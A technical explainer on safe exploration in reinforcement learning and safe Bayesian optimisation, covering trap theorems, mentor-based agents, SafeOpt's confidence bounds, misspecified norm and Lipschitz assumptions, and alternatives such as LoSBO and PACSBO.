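An event E stays accessible if some course of action, from some recurring situation, causes it with probability at least q. After j separate tries, the chance that E has not happened is at most (1 − q)ʲ, which goes to zero as j grows. If q is 0.001, ten thousand tries leave less than one chance in 20,000. Therefore, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, the slightly weaker result is that either the event happens or opportunities to cause it stop arising regularly.

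If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot with no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its normal power to act. This interpretation isn't part of the theorem, and it doesn't fit every case. They note that a chess program can't destroy itself and isn't impaired by that. An operator could also fence off a cliff and leave a robot otherwise free. But the theorem covers every event, so E could also be the death of a bystander or the collapse of a power grid. An agent unable to cause any such event would have to be very confined.

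### Asking for less

One objection is that nobody should want asymptotic optimality, because the proof depends on worlds where the sixth swerve off the road brings endless reward, and a sensible agent would ignore such worlds. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he never found out. Cohen and colleagues largely agree with the objection and conclude that safe exploration needs a different goal.

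Asymptotic optimality is weaker than sublinear regret in one respect. It requires the agent to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, whereas sublinear regret requires it to do as well as was possible from the beginning. Asymptotic optimality is demanding because of the range of worlds it covers. A designer who leaves out the worlds with magical swerves is making an assumption about the real world before the agent acts.

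A Bayesian agent gives unlikely worlds less weight instead of leaving them out. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until an unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability ¼ to the switch happening at the first step and ½ to it never happening. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never switch rises to at least 102/103. Another try is worth at most about 0.455, against 0.5 for the reliable action, so the agent stops exploring. If the better reward starts at step 200, the agent never finds out and gets half the reward it could have had from then on.

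The theorem doesn't apply to this agent because it isn't asymptotically optimal, but its safety depends on its prior. It stops because another try probably wouldn't be worthwhile. With a more optimistic prior it would have continued, even if each try carried some risk of ruin. Leike proves that a badly chosen prior can make a Bayesian agent follow any computable policy forever, as long as that policy keeps producing some minimum reward. Such an agent may never explore, even if exploring would be harmless.

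### Irreversible harm

Most learning theory avoids these results by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. The usual assumption is ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Another is that the agent returns to its starting point after each episode. Both assumptions rule out irreversible harm by definition, where irreversible harm is a loss that no later action can make up for.

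The definition of regret can also assume the problem of traps away, though less visibly. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that some theorems compare the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode, given what the agent did in earlier ones. If the agent falls into a trap in the third episode, every later comparison starts inside the trap, where no policy does well. An agent can therefore have low regret in this sense and still be ruined. Algorithms designed to achieve this kind of low regret in sufficiently general worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter.

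Many false assumptions do limited damage. An algorithm designed for noise with a bell-shaped distribution often performs only a little worse when the noise has another shape. Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity is different, because an algorithm that relies on it ignores exactly the events that matter most when the assumption is false.

Leike gives a weaker condition called recoverability. An agent might follow the worst possible policy for a while and then switch to the best one. The world is recoverable if the agent's expected loss in value, compared with following the best policy all along, goes to zero as the switch comes later. In a recoverable world, given some conditions on discounting, an agent whose expected gap from the optimal value goes to zero has sublinear regret. But the definition concerns only the agent's reward, so a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian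 and resumes its deliveries has recovered in this sense if its reward doesn't count the injury.

Designers can make an agent's mistakes recoverable for a while by training it in a simulator or a padded cage. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that a fall may break an arm but not a neck. Plaut and colleagues reply, in effect, that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once it leaves the laboratory.

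### Assumptions that can fill the gap

Plaut and colleagues, and Liaw and Plaut, sort earlier work by the assumption it uses to avoid the Heaven or Hell problem. Together, the two papers cover five kinds of assumption.

| Assumption | How it helps | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Known constraint | The agent can check an action before taking it | Someone can specify all the harmful actions |
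| Smoothness | A tested action limits how bad similar actions can be | Safety changes no faster than a stated rate |
| Safe fallback with known slack | The agent can retreat, and can spend the slack on exploring | The slack is real, and one trial can do only limited harm |
| Recoverable states | The agent can repair its mistakes | Every state has a way back, or someone resets the system |
| Mentor | Someone else acts when the agent doesn't know what is safe | The mentor is safe, and the agent knows when to ask |

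Methods often combine these assumptions. SafeOpt, for instance, needs both smoothness and safe starting settings. If a setting clears the safety limit by 2 units, and safety can change by at most 4 units per unit of distance, then every setting within half a unit is safe too. The dial at zero was useless because it sat exactly on the limit, which left no margin for inferring that any other setting was safe.

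Slack lets an agent explore without knowing anything about the actions it tries. Suppose the budget allows an average of 0.01 crashes per episode, the fallback policy causes 0.005, and an episode can contain at most one crash. If the agent explores in a fraction p of episodes and uses the fallback in the rest, it stays within budget as long as

(1 − p) × 0.005 + p × 1 ≤ 0.01

This allows p to be about 0.005, or one episode in 200, even if every exploratory episode ends in a crash. The calculation works for a limit on average cost, but it doesn't protect against the crash itself. If the possible damage has no upper bound, the permitted p is zero.

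### Asking a mentor

A mentor solves the Heaven or Hell problem by knowing which action leads to Heaven and which to Hell. An agent that always asked for help would be as safe as the mentor, but it would never become independent. Theorists have therefore tried to show that an agent can ask less and less often and still be safe.

In Kosoy's method, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both a world and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, so any action it sometimes takes is safe. It also takes a best long-term action with at least some fixed probability. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. The agent takes each action only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.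 The agent can end up doing much better than an advisor who chooses among safe actions almost at random.

With discount factor γ, regret as a share of the maximum shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of requests for help grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For γ = 0.9999, these factors are 0.1 and 10. But the worst-case bounds also contain a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, and ignoring other constants, the regret bound is uninformative until the agent plans over about a trillion steps.

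Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, whose prior includes all computable worlds. Mentee hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by doing so. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so this probability goes to zero, and in the limit its policy does at least as well as the mentor's. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with permanent traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps.

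Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent is safe overall. The agent can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues prefer to let a human veto actions where the human can recognise danger. In a complex world, however, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because the sequence is unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes that sequence.

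Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set out to bound the total chance of catastrophe. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x. The product of these probabilities over all steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes μ, and learns only what the mentor would do when it asks. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, the main assumption is

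|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

In words, using the mentor's advice for x′ in a similar situation x changes the risk only slightly.

This assumption alone is not enough. The paper proves that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The agent also needs to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The agent then predicts what the mentor would probably do, and acts on its own only if the mentor has already recommended that action in a similar situation.

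With these assumptions, the agent's extra risk over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as the planned run gets longer. An agent with a longer planned run uses a stricter test of familiarity from the start. If the mentor causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs, the agent's risk is still about 1%.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to earning reward in worlds with irreversible changes. The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic and constant factors, where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring those factors, the agent would ask on about 3% of steps in a run of a million if n is 1, and on about 53% if n is 10. The mentor need not be optimal, but has to follow a fixed policy and be available at every step. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have such a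 supervisor.

The agent must also measure exactly how similar two situations are. This amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. They give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares only sizes will treat the larger spot as familiar and won't ask for help.

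## Confidence bounds on an unknown safety function

An agent without a mentor needs another way to tell whether an unfamiliar action is close enough to a familiar one to be safe. SafeOpt uses statistics. The agent starts with a list of settings the user knows to be safe, called the seed, and adds settings that it can show to be safe using the results of its trials.

### A curve with error bars

As before, g(a) is the safety of setting a, and a setting counts as safe if g(a) is at least a threshold h. Each trial gives the agent a noisy measurement of g. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to these measurements. For every setting, tried or untried, the model predicts a value μ, with a standard deviation σ that measures the prediction's uncertainty.

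The predictions depend on a kernel, a function k(a, a′) that expresses how closely the values of g at two settings are related. The user chooses it in advance. A typical kernel equals 1 when the settings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on a number called the length scale. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the standard formulas:

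μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(a)

Here y lists the measurements so far, K is the table of kernel values between every pair of tried settings, and k(a) lists the kernel values between a and each tried setting. I is the identity matrix, and v is the noise variance that the user enters in the model. After a single measurement y₁ at setting a₁, with k(a, a) = 1, the formulas reduce to

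μ(a) = k(a, a₁) · y₁ / (1 + v)

σ²(a) = 1 − k(a, a₁)² / (1 + v)

Suppose v is 0.01 and the measurement is 1.313. At a₁, the model predicts 1.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. At a setting whose kernel value with a₁ is 0.9, it predicts 1.17 with a standard deviation of 0.445. Where the kernel value is 0, the measurement has no effect, so the model still predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

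### From error bars to safe settings

SafeOpt turns each prediction into a lower bound ℓ(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a) and an upper bound u(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a), where β sets the width of the error bars. It keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so a setting never drops off the list. A new setting a′ joins if some setting a already on the list satisfies

ℓ(a) − L · d(a, a′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two settings and L is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which g can change. Every setting within a radius of (ℓ(a) − h)/L therefore joins the list.

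Suppose the measured setting above has μ = 1.3 and σ = 0.1, with h = 0 and L = 2. With β = 3, the lower bound is 1.0, which certifies every setting within a distance of 0.5. With β = 6, the lower bound is 0.7 and the radius shrinks to 0.35. If the agent is tuning two gains, the smaller circle contains about half as many settings.

Many implementations leave out L and certify a setting if its own lower bound is above the threshold. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause did this in their experiments in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) because L is hard to estimate for an unknown function. In the example with β = 3, the setting with kernel value 0.9 has a lower bound of about −0.16, so this version would not yet try it.

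### Which safe setting to try next

The agent has two reasons to try a setting that is already on the list. The setting might have the best score, or measuring it might extend the list. Berkenkamp and colleagues call settings that meet the first condition potential maximizers and those that meet the second potential expanders. A setting is a potential maximizer if the upper bound on its score is at least as high as the best lower bound on the list. It is a potential expander if learning that its safety is as high as its upper bound would let the agent add a new setting to the list. SafeOpt picks the setting in either group that has the widest error bars.

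For example, suppose the score and the safety function are the same, as in the drone flights, with h = 0 and L = 2. The list holds A (bounds 1.0 and 1.6), B (0.2 and 1.2) and C (0.1 and 0.5). The best lower bound is 1.0, so A or B could be the best setting, but C could not. The nearest unlisted setting to B is 0.5 away, and trying B might certify it, since 1.2 − 2 × 0.5 is above zero. The nearest one to C is 0.3 away, and trying C could not certify it, since 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 is below zero. The agent tries B because its error bars are wider than A's.

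This procedure spends many trials at the edge of the safe region, even when the best setting is in the middle. StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), first extends the list and then optimises within it. GoOSE, by Turchetta and colleagues, is an add-on for optimisers that have no safety mechanism. The optimiser proposes a setting, and if the setting isn't on the list, GoOSE runs safe trials nearby until it can either certify the proposal or rule it out. In simulations, GoOSE found good settings in fewer trials than SafeOpt or StageOpt, but those simulations drew their test functions from the same Gaussian process that the algorithms used as a model.

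### One event for the whole run

The safety proof needs only one uncertain event, which is that the error bars are right: g(a) lies between ℓ(a) and u(a) for every setting and at every trial. Suppose this event occurs. The seed is safe by assumption. If every setting on the list before an update is safe, every setting on it afterwards is safe too. The old entries were safe already, and a new entry a′ joined because of some setting a for which

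g(a′) ≥ g(a) − L · d(a, a′) ≥ ℓ(a) − L · d(a, a′) ≥ h

The first inequality holds because g can't change faster than L allows, the second because the error bars are right, and the third because it is the condition for joining the list. By induction, the list never contains an unsafe setting. The agent tries only settings on the list, so it can violate the safety constraint only if the error bars are wrong somewhere, which happens with probability at most δ.

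This argument doesn't depend on the number of trials, so there are no separate risks to add up, unlike with Tokmak and colleagues' per-trial guarantee.

In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) prove that, with a fixed probability, the error bars in their variant of SafeOpt hold at every trial, however many there are. Their argument resembles one about gambling. Someone who starts with €1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching €100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at €100 would have an expected wealth of more than €1, which fair games can't produce. The proof uses the measurement noise to define a quantity that behaves like the gambler's wealth, and the error bars can fail only if this quantity exceeds a limit that depends on δ. The games stay fair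 even if the gambler chooses each stake after seeing the earlier results, and the agent may likewise choose each setting based on its earlier measurements.

The guarantee covers one run, so an operator who tunes a hundred drones separately still has a hundred risks to add up.

### How wide the error bars must be

The proof works only if β is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a formula that they derive from results in a 2012 doctoral thesis:

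β = B + (R/√v) · √( ln det(I + K/v) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

One of the two versions in their paper lacks a square root on the determinant. This makes β larger than necessary, so that version is still safe to use.

The measurement noise must be sub-Gaussian with parameter R, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The logarithm of the determinant grows with the information that the measurements provide about g. It grows faster when the agent measures unrelated settings than when it keeps measuring the same one.

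B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of g. The initials stand for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the set of functions that can be built by adding up copies of the kernel, centred at different settings and multiplied by weights, together with the limits of such sums. For a function with weights wᵢ at settings aᵢ, the norm is

‖g‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) )

A function has a large norm if it changes a lot between settings that the kernel treats as similar. If g differs by 1 between two settings with kernel value k, its norm is at least 1/√(2 − 2k). This lower bound is about 0.7 for unrelated settings (k = 0) and about 7 when k = 0.99.

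In the example with one measurement, let R be 0.1 and δ be 0.01. The square root is 3.7, so β = B + 3.7. If B is 2, β is 5.7, and the measurement certifies a radius of 0.36. If B is 10, β is 13.7, the lower bound falls just below zero, and the measurement certifies nothing new. The agent can compensate by repeating the trial. After twenty measurements of the same setting, with an average of 1.3, β rises slightly to 14.1, but σ falls to 0.022, and the radius is 0.49.

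Twenty measurements at unrelated settings would give a β of about 20. Reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million would raise β only to about 21, because most of the width comes from B and the information term.

An older formula uses the most information that any choice of settings could have provided, rather than the information in the actual measurements, which makes the error bars wider. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) instead computes the error bars by solving an optimisation problem, which takes little computation and makes them narrower than those from the 2012 results.

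Most users instead adopt rules of thumb, which are common even among theorists. Turchetta and colleagues proved their theorem for a calculated β but set β to 3 in their experiments. As of 2024, Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid bound. Their simulations produced violations both when β was fixed at 2 and when B was too small.

### What the theorem assumes

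The full list of premises is longer than the phrase "with high probability" suggests:

- The seed contains at least one setting, and every setting in it is safe.
- The agent chooses from a finite set of settings, usually a grid.
- The function g belongs to the space of functions that the kernel generates, and its norm is at most B.
- The function g changes no faster than L.
- The measurement errors average zero whatever has happened before, and they are sub-Gaussian with a value of R that the user knows.
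- The user calculates β from the formula and doesn't adjust the kernel during the run.
- The function g stays the same throughout the run, and the agent can try any setting on the list at any time.

Engineers can often judge the seed, the noise and L from experience. L, for example, might be how many centimetres closer to an obstacle a drone could fly if a gain rose by one unit. B has no such interpretation, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a number for it from realistic knowledge about a machine, except in trivial cases. Simply choosing a very large B can stop the agent from exploring. Estimating L or B from data is circular, because the trials that supply the data already have to be safe.

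The premise about the kernel covers its length scale as well as its formula, because a function that belongs to the space of one kernel may not belong to the space of another that differs only in length scale. In many applications of Bayesian optimization, users refit the length scale as data arrive, which the theorem doesn't allow.

### The best setting within reach

SafeOpt is also guaranteed to eventually find a setting close to the best one it can reach through safe steps. The safely reachable set is built by starting with the seed and adding every setting that the rule would certify if the agent knew g to within a chosen precision. This step is repeated with the larger set until no more settings can be added. The theorem of Turchetta and colleagues bounds the number of measurements the agent needs to find a near-best setting in this set. The bound grows in proportion to the number of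 reachable settings, and halving the permitted error at least quadruples it.

The reachable set can be much smaller than the set of all safe settings. Everything within a certified radius is safe, so a certified step can't jump over an unsafe setting. If a drone has a single adjustable gain and values between 0.40 and 0.41 make it crash, an agent that starts at 0.3 will never try 0.5, even if 0.5 is the best gain.

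The steps an agent can certify as safe may also be shorter than the grid spacing. Suppose the safest setting in reach clears the threshold by 0.5 and L is 2. Even with perfect measurements, the agent can certify only a radius of 0.25 around that setting, so on a grid with a spacing of 0.3 it cannot reach any new settings.

*GoSafe* (2021) reports experiments on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, in which SafeOpt stayed at the best setting in its initial region while the GoSafe algorithm found a better one outside it. GoSafe can try settings that are not on the list of safe ones, but it needs a backup controller that can safely take over in the middle of a trial if it starts to go wrong. SafeOpt does not need one.

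### Doing without the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant called LoSBO that needs no value for B. It certifies a new setting a′ from a single measurement y at setting a if

y − m − L · d(a, a′) ≥ h

where m is the largest possible measurement error. The true safety of a is at least y − m, so a′ is safe by the same reasoning as before. If L and m are correct, this guarantee is certain, with no δ. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among safe settings, so a bad model can waste trials but can't cause a violation.

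They compared LoSBO with SafeOpt on 100 simulated functions, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each function. SafeOpt had the correct B and a properly calculated β. Neither method caused a safety violation, but SafeOpt failed to start in 30% of runs, compared with 0.02% for LoSBO. On average, SafeOpt's final choice was 82% of the way from the safety threshold to the best possible value, and LoSBO's was 91%.

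LoSBO requires a hard limit on measurement errors, which normally distributed noise doesn't have. Repeating a measurement narrows SafeOpt's error bars but doesn't reduce m. There is also no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting. Stenger and colleagues report that engineers have since used the method to tune the controllers that keep cars in position on the road.

### Cheaper calculations

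SafeOpt needs a lot of computing power. The time for a standard Gaussian process update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. The grid also grows quickly, from 10,000 settings for two gains with a hundred values each to 100 million for four. Fiedler and colleagues consider such methods impractical for more than about three parameters. They offer a second variant that needs no grid and searches within the circles that LoSBO has certified.

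Baumann and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance w of each setting. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, needs a safe seed, sub-Gaussian noise, a finite set of settings and a known L, but not B. One part of its error bars comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The other part is L · w, which more data can't reduce, because g can differ by up to that much between a setting and its neighbours. The team used L = 1.75 and w = 0.5 for a robot arm, so the error bars always extended at least 0.875 on either side.

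The simulated arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. CoLSafe's safe set stopped growing within 60 trials, while SafeOpt's grew more slowly but ended up larger. By the last of 410 trials, SafeOpt took about an hour on a laptop to suggest the next setting, and CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. The team then tuned three gains on a physical arm with seven joints, starting from the manufacturer's controller. CoLSafe improved on that controller faster than SafeOpt did and caused no failures.

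*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) adapts this approach to an agent that moves around, such as a planetary rover. Such an agent also needs a safe route to each place and back. The algorithm stores running totals for each place on a map and updates only those near the latest measurement, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements. It assumes a finite map, a known L and full knowledge of where each move leads. On real Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe places as a method based on Gaussian processes, without a safety violation.

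Trials can also take longer than computation. In a mobile phone network, testing one antenna setting may take a day. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, therefore start SafeOpt with about ten data points from a similar antenna. To tune an antenna's tilt, they look for another antenna that responds similarly to changes in beam width, and assume that it will also respond similarly to tilt. In simulations, this reduced the number of trials needed early on. In one example, the added data also gave the agent three separate safe regions to start from, so it was not confined to the region around its seed. But SafeOpt's theorem covers noisy measurements of g itself, and the differences between two antennas are not zero-mean random noise. The guarantee therefore holds only if the error bars also allow for these differences.

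## When the model's assumptions are wrong

If a drone crashes while SafeOpt is tuning it, either the run was among the fraction δ that the theorem allows to fail, or one of the theorem's assumptions was false. The theorem limits the probability of failure to δ only when its assumptions hold, so a user can set δ to one in a million and still get unsafe runs every day if one of them is false. This kind of mismatch between a guarantee's assumptions and the world is called misspecification.

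### Which step of the proof fails

The proof that a newly certified setting a′ is safe links three inequalities. The first, g(a′) ≥ g(a) − L · d(a, a′), depends on L. The second, g(a) ≥ ℓ(a), depends on the error bars. The algorithm checks the third itself before it adds a′ to the list.

| Mistake | False premise | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| L is too small | g changes no faster than L | The first inequality can fail, so the certified radius can contain unsafe settings |
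| The kernel has the wrong form | g belongs to the kernel's function space | The second inequality can fail whatever the value of B |
| The length scale is too long | g belongs to that space and its norm is at most B | The second inequality can fail because σ is too small, and B may be too small as well |
| B is too small | The norm of g is at most B | The second inequality can fail because β is too small |
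| The noise model is wrong | Measurement errors average zero and are sub-Gaussian with a known R | The second inequality can fail because errors add up faster than β allows |
| β is a constant chosen by habit | The user calculates β from the formula | The second inequality has no proven probability of holding |

β equals B plus a noise term, so a user who sets B to 2.5 for a function whose norm is 10 makes β too small by 7.5.

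The effect of a wrong length scale depends on the kernel. With the squared exponential kernel, a longer length scale shrinks the function space, so it may no longer contain g. With Matérn kernels, the space contains the same functions at every length scale, but their norms change. Suppose g changes by 1 over a distance of 0.1. Under a common Matérn kernel, its norm must be at least 1.0 with a length scale of 0.1 and at least 2.7 with a length scale of 0.4. The longer length scale therefore requires a larger B, but it also lowers the model's uncertainty about untried settings.

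The effect of a wrong noise assumption can get worse with more data. Take the earlier example with B = 2, and suppose a distance sensor always reads 0.3 too high. After one measurement, the error bars extend 0.57 either side of the prediction and still contain the true value. After twenty measurements of the same setting, they extend only 0.14, and the true value lies outside them. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a weaker one, that the user can draw samples from the noise distribution, but it still assumes that the user knows the norm.

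### Experiments on functions with a known norm

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often such mistakes lead to failures. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and set β to 2. On average, the function went outside the error bars at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

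The number of failures varied widely between functions. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the roughly 4,450 that would result if 27 functions always failed and 73 never did. Fixing β at 2 therefore does little harm for many functions but fails with most data sets for some, which puts the user in a position like that of the drone buyer in the factory example.

All the measurements lay between 0 and 1, so three quarters of the interval contained no data. Far from any data, the model predicts 0 with error bars of about ±2, whereas a function with a norm of 10 can reach values as high as 10 or as low as −10. Wrong error bars are dangerous only when the agent relies on them, and a function that rises above its error bars is safer than predicted. The team therefore also ran SafeOpt, in the same simulations that compared it with LoSBO. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's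 average, calculated L from the function's steepest slope plus a 10% margin, and started from a random safe setting. In runs where the algorithm calculated β, they set δ to 0.01.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that failed to start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 89% |
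| SafeOpt, B = 10 (the true norm) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 91% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe with β fixed at 2. With B set to 2.5, the number of unsafe runs was 1,338, compared with the roughly 100 allowed by the permitted failure probability δ.

SafeOpt's guarantee is frequentist, so it must hold for each function separately. With B = 2.5, it failed for at least one function, whose true risk was more than 13 times the stated 1%. The average over all 100 functions was 0.86%, so someone who pooled the results would wrongly conclude that the guarantee had held. Both faulty versions also started more reliably and found better settings than the correct one, so an engineer who tunes B or β for performance will tend to move them in the unsafe direction.

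In a further experiment, Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale of a Matérn kernel four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, because the overall rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function, but both are far above 1%. A length scale five times too short mainly hurt performance. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn space, with the correct length scale, made little difference. They suspect that the length scale matters more than the kernel's form.

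### What synthetic functions can show

These experiments disprove the idea that β = 2 is safe in general, because SafeOpt failed often on a function that met the theorem's other premises. They don't show how often a real drone would crash, because the percentages depend on the chosen norm, where the threshold is set and how the functions are generated. Fiedler and colleagues note that one of their two methods produces bumpier functions, which are harder for the error bars to contain. Engineers have reported success with β = 2 or 3 on many machines, but real safety functions may be smoother than the synthetic ones, or there may have been too few runs to reveal the failures.

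The clean results for the correct versions add little to the theorems, because they depended on information that nobody tuning a real machine has. The team could give SafeOpt the exact norm because they had built the functions, and they could calculate L by inspecting every slope, including those in the unsafe region.

### Why nobody can supply the norm bound

In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) calculate the norms of some simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1. They use three Matérn kernels, each requiring smoother functions than the one before.

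| Function | Norm under kernel 1 | Norm under kernel 2 | Norm under kernel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(2πx) | 4.5 | 21.2 | 64.7 |
| exp(−0.5x) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| \|x\| | 1.5 | infinite | infinite |

The norm of sin(2πx) varies by a factor of 14 between kernels, although the function's steepest slope is always about 6.3, while the norm of exp(−0.5x) barely changes. The kink in |x| makes its norm infinite under the two smoother kernels, and a machine that hits a stop or reaches its maximum thrust can produce such a kink. Even an engineer who knew the safety function exactly would have to calculate its norm separately for each kernel.

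In practice, engineers know things like the largest force a motor can produce or how quickly a system responds. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that converts this kind of knowledge into a value for the norm. One formula expresses the norm as a kind of energy in which rapid wiggles count more than slow ones. This helps explain what the norm measures, but applying the formula requires the full frequency content of a function that nobody has measured.

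Measurements can't supply an upper bound either. For data without noise, Wenzel and colleagues give the standard error bound

|g(a) − s(a)| ≤ P(a) · √( ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² )

Here s is the curve with the smallest norm that passes through all the data, and P(a) depends only on the kernel and on where the measurements are. The user can calculate ‖s‖, which is never larger than ‖g‖. The difference under the square root measures the part of g that the data haven't revealed. Between any two measured settings, g might have a narrow dip, which a safety guarantee has to rule out. Such a dip would raise ‖g‖ without changing any measurement, so finite data give only a lower bound on ‖g‖.

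Choosing a huge B doesn't solve the problem, because it can keep the agent from exploring. In the experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, 30% of runs failed to start with the true B and 68% failed with twice that value. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a B five times too large left the agent with no setting it could try. It is also unclear what counts as huge, since a B of 50 is more than ten times the norm of sin(2πx) under the first kernel but too small under the third.

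### Resting safety on a slope limit

The safety guarantee of LoSBO, the alternative from Fiedler and colleagues, does not depend on the kernel, B or β. LoSBO subtracts the largest possible measurement error, m, from a reading and divides the remaining margin above the threshold by L to get a certified radius. Users can therefore retune the kernel and β during a run without affecting safety.

The safety guarantee then depends on L and m. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation, and say that practitioners must judge the assumptions case by case. Stenger and colleagues also suggest simulation but warn that finding an upper bound on L is not easy. Tokmak and colleagues (2025) object that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm.

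An example from that paper shows how L can be underestimated. A system's distance from its target is multiplied by a at every step, so it slowly approaches the target if a is 0.9999 and drifts away if a is 1.0001. If it starts at distance 1, the distances after 100 steps are 0.99 and 1.01, a slope of about 100 per unit of a. After 10,000 steps they are 0.37 and 2.72, a slope of nearly 12,000. An engineer who derives L from short trials will get a value far too small for long ones. With the correct value, a safety margin of 1 certifies a radius of less than 0.0001, so the agent can hardly explore. Safety functions often become steep at the edge of stability, where an accurate L matters most.

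LoSBO also fails if a measurement error exceeds m. Suppose a setting's true safety is 0.1, with h = 0, L = 2 and m = 0.1, and a sensor glitch produces a reading of 1.1. The rule certifies a radius of 0.5, although the true value justifies only 0.05. Settings never leave the list, so one glitch can make unsafe settings available for the rest of the run. If the noise is normally distributed and the user sets m at three standard deviations, there is about a 13% chance that at least one reading in 100 trials is too high by more than m.

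Even with a correct m, LoSBO can cause false alarms. A safe setting near the threshold can produce a reading below h, which may trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling m to avoid this, as they did in their experiments, but this slows exploration. They also suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in some unusual situations, though they never observed this.

### Estimating the norm from data

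*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but estimates it from the measurements. The algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise and vary elsewhere, and whose norms are easy to calculate. It then requires B to be at least the average of these norms plus a statistical margin. In examples with a true norm of 1, the required value was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

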